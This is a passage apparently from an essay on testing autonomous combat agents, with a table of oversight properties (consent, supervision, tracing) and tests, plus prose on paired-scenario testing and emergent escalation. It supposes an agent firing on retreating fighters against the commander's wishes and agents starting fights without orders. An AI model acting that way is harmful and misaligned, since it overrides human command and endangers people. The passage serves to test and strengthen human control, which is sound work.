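| Informed consent | The agent holds fire until a pilot who has seen the evidence approves | Plant wrong targets and count how many the pilot refuses |
| Supervision | Warnings come early enough, and the stop order works even if the agent has failed | Compare warning times with those of slow pilots, and send stop orders over a delayed link |
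| Tracking | The agent's behaviour changes when a relevant fact changes, and not otherwise | Run pairs of scenarios that differ in one fact |
| Tracing | A named person understands the agent and accepts responsibility | Ask that person to predict its behaviour in new scenarios |
| Spread control | Every judgement about the target belongs to someone | Insert an error during planning and see who catches it |
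| Relational | The agent reports its own problems in time to be useful | Weaken its link or sensors and time the warning |
| Extended | Superiors don't create needless haste | Compare the time pilots took with the time they had |

The paired scenarios could reveal faults that don't show up in an ordinary score. Suppose an agent fires in 95 of 100 simulated attacks by enemy fighters, which looks excellent. Testers then rerun each scenario with everything the same except that the fighter breaks off and turns for home. If the commander wanted to spare retreating aircraft and the agent still fires in 30 of the 100 reruns, it is partly responding to something other than the threat. Other pairs should change only an irrelevant fact, such as the direction the fighter approaches from, and the agent's decision should stay the same.

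The tracing test may be the hardest for people to pass. In the computer game described earlier, only about half the players correctly predicted one choice by an agent that followed a few fixed rules. A mission commander would have to do much better with a learned agent, and repeat the test after any update that changed its behaviour.

To find unintended interactions, developers can test their agent in simulated encounters with many stand-ins for the opponent's software, including copies of itself with more aggressive or more cautious settings, and look for fights that start even though neither side has orders to attack first. This would expose some dangerous interactions, but an opponent's real agent might still behave unlike any of the stand-ins.
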